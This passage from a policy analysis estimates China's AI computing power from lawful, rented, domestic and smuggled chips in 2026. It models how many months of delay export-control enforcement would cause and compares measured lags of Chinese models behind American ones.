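The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

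The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, that revenue would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million B300s, or about 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. This is only a rough indication of the computing power at stake, because some of the money would have paid for other equipment and some of the chips would have served customers outside China. Even if only a third of the chips were for Chinese companies, their rented computing power would have roughly doubled in a year.

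If the rule works, smuggled chips will become more valuable to Chinese laboratories. National Law Review observes that there was less reason to risk moving chips into China while renting them in Malaysia was apparently legal. Demand for the chips won't disappear, and the data centres that lose Chinese customers will have spare hardware.

### Do the totals agree?

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, which matches the total implied by Epoch AI's figures. The two totals are not independent, though, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

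ChinaTalk also estimates China's total number of chips from how much AI the country uses. It estimates that serving every user and business takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. Adding the 128,000 for training gives 558,000. ChinaTalk assumes that this is 20% of China's chips, which puts the total at 2.8 million. The total would be 5.6 million if the share in use were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

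This calculation seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work, so the 20% should apply only to those running. ChinaTalk's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year would occupy an average of about 34,000 chips. Adding the 237,000 for inference makes 271,000, and dividing by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The range would be 0.9 to 2.7 million.

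The demand estimate therefore doesn't confirm the supply estimate. The supply estimate is still better because it is partly based on company sales figures, while the 20% is little more than an educated guess. China could also have bought more chips than it can use.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Before the summer of 2026, Grunewald forecast how much AI computing power China would acquire that year, excluding rented chips. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of the total to come from legally acquired H200s, about 25% from chips Huawei made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries.

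At Grunewald's rate of 3.8 H200s to a B300, his forecast comes to about 1.2 million H100e, including 730,000 H200s. He was close on how many H200s would be available to China, since the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and the few tens of thousands on the mainland nearly add up to 730,000. But Beijing kept most of them out, so China got to use far fewer than he forecast.

Grunewald's estimate for Huawei seems too low. It is a quarter of his total, or about 300,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is almost three times that. He and Epoch AI may classify some chips differently, since he counted Ascend chips made abroad separately.

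His total could still turn out about right. Suppose 50,000 H200s reach the mainland in 2026, Huawei makes 880,000 H100e and smugglers bring in 350,000 to 700,000, as in the earlier scenarios of halved and steady smuggling. China would then acquire 1.3 to 1.6 million H100e, or 340,000 to 430,000 B300-equivalents. But smuggling would make up a much larger share than the 15% or less in his forecast:

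| H200s that reach the mainland | Smuggled share if smugglers bring 350,000 H100e | If they bring 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 27% | 43% |
| 650,000 | 19% | 31% |

These shares would be lower if they included graphics cards and Chinese chips from companies other than Huawei. They also treat the same rated speed as equally useful on an Ascend and an Nvidia chip, which understates how important smuggled chips are for training.

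The main sources compare as follows. The sizes are a mixture of stocks and yearly flows, so they shouldn't be added together:

| Source | Size in H100e | Legality | Usefulness for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully through 2025 | 460,000 | Lawful when bought | Good for H800s, poor for H20s |
| H200s on the mainland | About 30,000–60,000 | Lawful with an American licence and Beijing's approval | High |
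| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Beijing has not approved import to the mainland | High, but mostly unusable where they are |
| Chinese-designed chips through 2025 | 904,000 | Lawful to buy in China, but many contain dies that TSMC made in breach of American rules | Moderate to poor |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Lawful to buy in China, but some contain smuggled memory | Moderate for the 910C and 950DT, poor for the 950PR |
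| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to about 1 million, possibly more | Largely unrestricted until November 2026, now subject to licensing above 758 H100s | High |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 | Illegal under American law | High |

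## How much delay a change in smuggling causes

A country that loses chips falls behind by the time the leaders take to grow by the same factor. If the leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year and a country loses four fifths of its chips, it falls a year further behind. For any other loss:

delay in months = 12 × ln(*S* / (*S* − *M*)) / ln *g*

Here *S* is all the computing power the country has, *M* is the smuggled part it loses, and *g* is the factor by which the leaders' training runs grow each year. No published study seems to give a formula for this, so this one is original and is a rough guide.

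Epoch AI says the known smuggling cases, at almost 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China got lawfully or made itself, which puts that supply at 1.2 million. Adding the median of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives an *S* of 1.86 million. If *g* is 5, the trend in frontier training since 2020, losing all the smuggled chips would set China back 3.3 months. (With the slightly lower lawful total of 1.1 million used earlier, it would be 3.5.)

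The delay is longer if the leaders grow more slowly, because they then take longer to get as far ahead. The world's supply of chips roughly tripled in 2025, and sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year:

| Smuggled through 2025, in H100e | Share of China's total | Delay if *g* is 5 | If *g* is 3 | If *g* is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 1.6 months | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
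| 660,000 | 35% | 3.3 months | 4.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 1,600,000 | 57% | 6.3 months | 9.3 months | 11.1 months |

The formula also works in reverse. For losing the smuggled chips to cost *d* months, they must make up this share of the country's total:

share = 1 − *g*^(−*d*/12)

With *g* at 5, a delay of one month requires a share of 13%, three months 33%, six months 55% and a year 80%. Each further month of delay takes more smuggled chips than the one before.

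### Stopping the flow

These delays assume that China loses every chip ever smuggled in, but enforcement can only stop new ones from arriving. Suppose China gets 930,000 H100e in 2026 from Huawei and licensed H200s, and smugglers would bring in another 700,000. China would end the year with 3.49 million H100e if the smuggling continued and 2.79 million if enforcement stopped all of it on January 1. That difference amounts to a delay of 1.7 months if *g* is 5.

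Stopping half of that flow would set China back about 0.8 months by the end of the year. If the yearly amounts stayed the same, stopping all of it would cause a delay of 2.4 months after two years and 2.8 months after three. So even a very successful crackdown would take years to cause a delay as long as the 3.3 months China gains from the smuggled chips it already has.

### Where the formula goes wrong

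The formula counts only computation, but training methods also improve. If efficiency triples every year and Chinese laboratories get the new methods as quickly as anyone, the leaders' effective computation grows fifteenfold a year, and a given shortage of chips puts China fewer months behind. How long China would take to recover depends on how fast its own supply grows. Without smuggled chips, its supply of 1.2 million H100e would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 2026.

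| What is growing | Factor per year | Delay from losing 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' training computation | 5 | 3.3 months |
| The same, with efficiency tripling | 15 | 1.9 months |
| China's lawful computing power | 1.8 | 9 months |
| The same, with efficiency tripling | 5.3 | 3.1 months |

The nine-month figure is how long China would need to recover the same number of operations. It would probably recover the same capability sooner, because better methods would reduce the number of operations needed. With these efficiency gains included, the delay is two to three months, so the 3.3 figure is probably a little high in this respect.

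**Remote access.** *S* leaves out chips rented abroad. If Chinese laboratories can use another million H100e in other countries, smuggled chips are a smaller part of their total, and losing them causes a delay of only 2.0 months. The November 2026 rule on renting could therefore make smuggling matter more. If China lost both the rented and the smuggled chips, the delay would be 6.5 months.

Buyers who can't get smuggled chips will look for other chips. If they replaced half of the lost computing power, the delay would fall from 3.3 months to 1.5. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the delay would fall to about a week.

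Chinese chips are a poorer replacement for smuggled ones. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost. If they did no training on Chinese chips, the relevant total would be the 460,000 H100e of foreign chips that China bought lawfully plus the smuggled ones, and losing the smuggled ones would cause a delay of 6.6 months. The actual delay for training should be between 3.3 and 6.6 months, before any allowance for renting.

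**Concentration.** The formula treats the country as a single laboratory, but the measured lag depends on the country's best model. If SemiAnalysis is right about DeepSeek's chips, 10,000 of its 28,000 H100e came from smuggled H100s, and losing them would delay it by about 3.3 months. The delay would be a year for a laboratory that got four fifths of its computing power from smugglers, while a laboratory with no smuggled chips would not be directly delayed. If the best laboratory could outbid the others for the remaining chips, or the Chinese government reserved them for it, the country's best model might come out on time while other laboratories' models came out much later.

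**Research.** Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, so the country may discover new methods more slowly. The formula leaves this out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that leading companies can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. It describes this speedup as small or moderate so far but predicts that it will grow within a few years. A chip shortage could then put a country further behind each year even if the shortage stayed the same size.

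### How far behind Chinese models are

A three-month delay would be large compared with the existing lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated the gap for open-weight models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured the model's lag on ECI and on the Artificial Analysis Index, another combined score.

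| Estimate | Models compared with the American frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models in 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, using ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 |

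The figures differ partly because they compare different models. The open-weight figures compare open models with closed ones, but not all open models come from China, and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. The figures also cover different periods. Epoch AI's average of seven months covers three years, while its figure of four months covers only part of 2026.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. By DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included two sets of tasks that developers could not easily have trained on, and placed V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4-Pro came within three percentage points of the much newer GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. But on an unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5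 scored 78%.

CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and compares each Chinese model with the American trend. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

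The Decoder reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. A faster American trend line would fit that reading, but CAISI's text gives only a lead of roughly eight months, not growth rates. UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing for open models. It was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, which reported the estimate alongside tests of hacking ability. The Indian broadcaster NDTV names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro as the Chinese models that had caught up to within four to seven months.

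How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best public American models in tests of building web pages, which challenged the usual estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

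The Artificial Analysis figure is so low partly because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, according to scaling01. K3 did best in those areas. It did much worse on hard mathematics, where it was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

Other measures cannot be converted into months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trail by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The last two points on a test may take a week or half a year of progress, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

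Even on a scale designed to rise steadily, the same gap between models can give two estimates of delay. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, open models would take about seven months to close their average gap of eight points. But Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which produced the eight-point figure, found a lag of four months. The estimates probably differ because new models arrive in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points grows immediately, but the Chinese model may have come out only four months after the older American model it matches.

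Most lag estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that China has now. scaling01 also estimates how long China will take to reach the leaders' present level. On its trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This lag is longer than the backward-looking one because scaling01 expects Chinese models to improve more slowly. Lags based on release dates may understate the American lead if American companies hold back their best models for safety testing. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos in February, six weeks before the announcement.

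### How much of the lag comes from chips

The formula predicts a much longer lag than any measured so far. Epoch AI treats a tenfold gap in computing power between Chinese and leading American laboratories as typical. With *g* at 5, the formula puts the Chinese laboratories 17 months behind, but their average lag since 2023 is seven months.

The mismatch is even larger between individual models. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which the formula converts to a delay of almost three years. Alibaba's model came out 16 days after Grok 4 and scored only 2.2 ECI points lower, which is about two months of progress. This is an extreme case, because Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4's training used computation inefficiently.

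Copying probably explains much of the mismatch. Epoch AI guesses that training on the outputs of leading models lets a laboratory use several times less computation. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. If copying reduces the computation needed by a factor of four, the tenfold gap is effectively a 2.5-fold gap, for which the formula gives 6.8 months. That is very close to the measured average, although the factor of four is little more than a guess.

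The delay from losing smuggled chips depends on whether copying still saves as much when a laboratory has fewer chips. If copying always saves a factor of four, losing the smuggled chips adds the full 3.3 months, and China's lag would grow from about seven months to ten. But laboratories that fall further behind have more to copy, so copying may save them more. If it always removes the same proportion of the lag that the formula predicts, losing the smuggled chips adds only about 1.3 months. The actual delay could be anywhere between these two estimates, and nobody seems to have the data to settle it.

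"The share of the lag due to chips" therefore has no clear meaning. In the example, the chip shortage adds 17 months and copying takes away ten. A crackdown on copying could lengthen the lag even if the number of chips stayed the same. If Chinese laboratories could save only a factor of two, the lag would be 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and links it to such a crackdown, export controls and the state of Chinese chips.

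Part of the lag would remain even if China had all the chips it wanted. A lab that learned exactly how a new American model worked the day it was released would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. American labs also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for lower prices in China, and this helps them attract talent.

Money is another limit. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan blames the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories on both export controls and a lack of capital, particularly at start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If these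 companies could not afford many more chips in an open market, the controls hold them back less than the tenfold gap suggests.

This argument doesn't fit every Chinese company. Buyers in China spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban, and DeepSeek's founder has said money was never the problem. The controls may also reduce investment, since companies have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy.

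No published study seems to have measured the causal effect of smuggled chips on the lag. The best evidence would come from a sudden change in supply that affected some laboratories but not others. The November 2026 rule could provide such a change, because some Chinese laboratories depend on rented chips far more than others. But American companies are restricting distillation at the same time, and only a handful of laboratories can be compared. An effect of one to three months would also be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's measured lag has swung between four and 14 months since 2023.

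### The threshold under three tests

How many chips would have to be smuggled in 2026 for the controls to stop slowing China depends on what counts as no longer being slowed. Three tests give the following answers, in H100e:

| Test | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying one laboratory | 150,000 | 2.5 million | 14 million |
| Removing a delay of 3, 6 or 9 months | 400,000 | 2.0 million | 4.3 million |
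| Matching growth of 2, 2.5 or 3 times | 930,000 | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |

**Supplying one laboratory.** The yearly flow of smuggled chips into the country must equal the laboratory's yearly need divided by its share of that flow. The needs for 2026 are 55,000 H100e for a close follower, 920,000 for a laboratory keeping up with SpaceXAI and 5.2 million for one keeping up with OpenAI. The table assumes a share of 37%, the rough figure based on Moonshot's Blackwells. It also assumes the laboratory buys no chips lawfully and rents none from cloud companies, which makes the thresholds too high for most laboratories.

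**Removing a delay.** Smuggling removes a delay of *d* months if it adds enough chips to the lawful stock *L*:

smuggled stock needed = *L* × (*g*^(*d*/12) − 1)

If China added 930,000 H100e lawfully during 2026, its lawful stock would reach 2.13 million by the end of the year. With *g* at 5, China would then need a smuggled stock of about 1.06 million to cut its delay by three months. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China already had 660,000 smuggled H100e, so smugglers would have to bring in about 400,000 more.

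The choice of three, six or nine months is political. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. Someone who thinks every month counts would set the threshold far below 400,000 chips and would conclude that the smuggling of past years was already enough to matter.

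**Matching the rival's growth.** If China's computing power grows by the same factor as the leaders', the gap between them stays the same in proportion, and the lag has no reason to grow. China needs its existing 1.86 million H100e to grow by the leaders' factor *r*:

smuggled flow needed = 1.86 million × (*r* − 1) − 930,000

The central case uses the growth rate of world chip sales, 2.5 times a year. Without smuggling, China's stock would grow only 1.5 times in 2026, and China would fall another 3.8 months behind under the delay formula. Smuggling 700,000 H100e would reduce the added delay to 2.1 months.

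To meet this test, China only has to keep its proportion of the rival's computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. Matching the computing power of the five largest American owners would take about 20 million smuggled H100e in 2026.

The three central cases require between 1.9 and 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 740,000 to a million B200s or B300s. If smugglers moved as many chips as in 2025, all of them Blackwells, they would bring in only about 700,000 H100e. That would exceed the low cases for supplying a laboratory and removing a delay, but no others. If smuggling grew with world sales, it would reach about 1.2 million H100e and also exceed the low case for growth. SemiAnalysis's estimate allows for up to 3.1 million H100e in 2026, which would exceed all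 three central cases.

Concentrating smuggled chips in one laboratory could change the result more than any plausible growth in smuggling. If Beijing sent every smuggled chip to one Chinese laboratory, the thresholds in the first row would fall to 55,000, 920,000 and 5.2 million H100e. A flow of 1.2 million H100e would then be enough to keep that laboratory level with SpaceXAI.

Lawful imports affect the tests in opposite ways. If Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong, smugglers would need to supply 600,000 fewer H100e for China to match American growth. But they would need to supply about 690,000, up from 400,000, for smuggling to save China three months, because each smuggled chip would add proportionally less to a larger stock. The second effect matters most to a government deciding whether to spend money on enforcement, because it reduces what enforcement can achieve.

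### A country with no other supply

If smugglers supply all of a country's AI chips, *S* equals *M* and the formula divides by zero, which means the country would never catch up without smuggling. In practice, it would keep the chips it already had for a few years, but its computing power would stop growing. It would therefore fall another 12 months behind every year, apart from whatever it gained from better methods.

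The formula also applies to partial cuts. Halving such a country's chips delays its AI development by 5.2 months, and removing nine tenths delays it by 17 months, whether it started with 2,000 chips or 200,000. Losing half of its smuggled stock would delay China by only about 1.5 months, because most of its computing power comes from other sources.

Russia and Iran come closest to this case. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, quotes a lawyer who says most chip sales to Russia are illegal or need a licence that American officials often refuse. The smuggled chips known to reach Russia are mainly cheap, common ones. A Ukrainian government agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them from the United States, but those Gerut describes are mostly parts like microcontrollers, which are useless for training large models.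 There seems to be no public estimate of how many AI chips either country has.

Either country would have to smuggle in a laboratory's whole stock, since it couldn't build on chips it already had. By the end of 2026, a close follower of the leaders would need about 92,000 H100e, or 37,000 B200s or B300s. At $50,000 per H100e for a finished data centre, this would cost $4.6 billion before any smuggler's premium. A single very large operation could probably supply the chips. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in two months. Those servers would amount to about 29,000 H100e, almost a third of what the laboratory would need. A laboratory keeping up with SpaceXAI would need about 1.5 million H100e and $75 billion, which is hard to imagine for either country.

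Russia and Iran could get capable models much more cheaply by downloading them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones by Epoch AI's measure. The two countries would then need chips only to run and adapt the models, and a few thousand smuggled chips could make a real difference. They would still depend on foreign developers for each new generation of models. China could also sell them its own AI chips without American permission, though it has few to spare.
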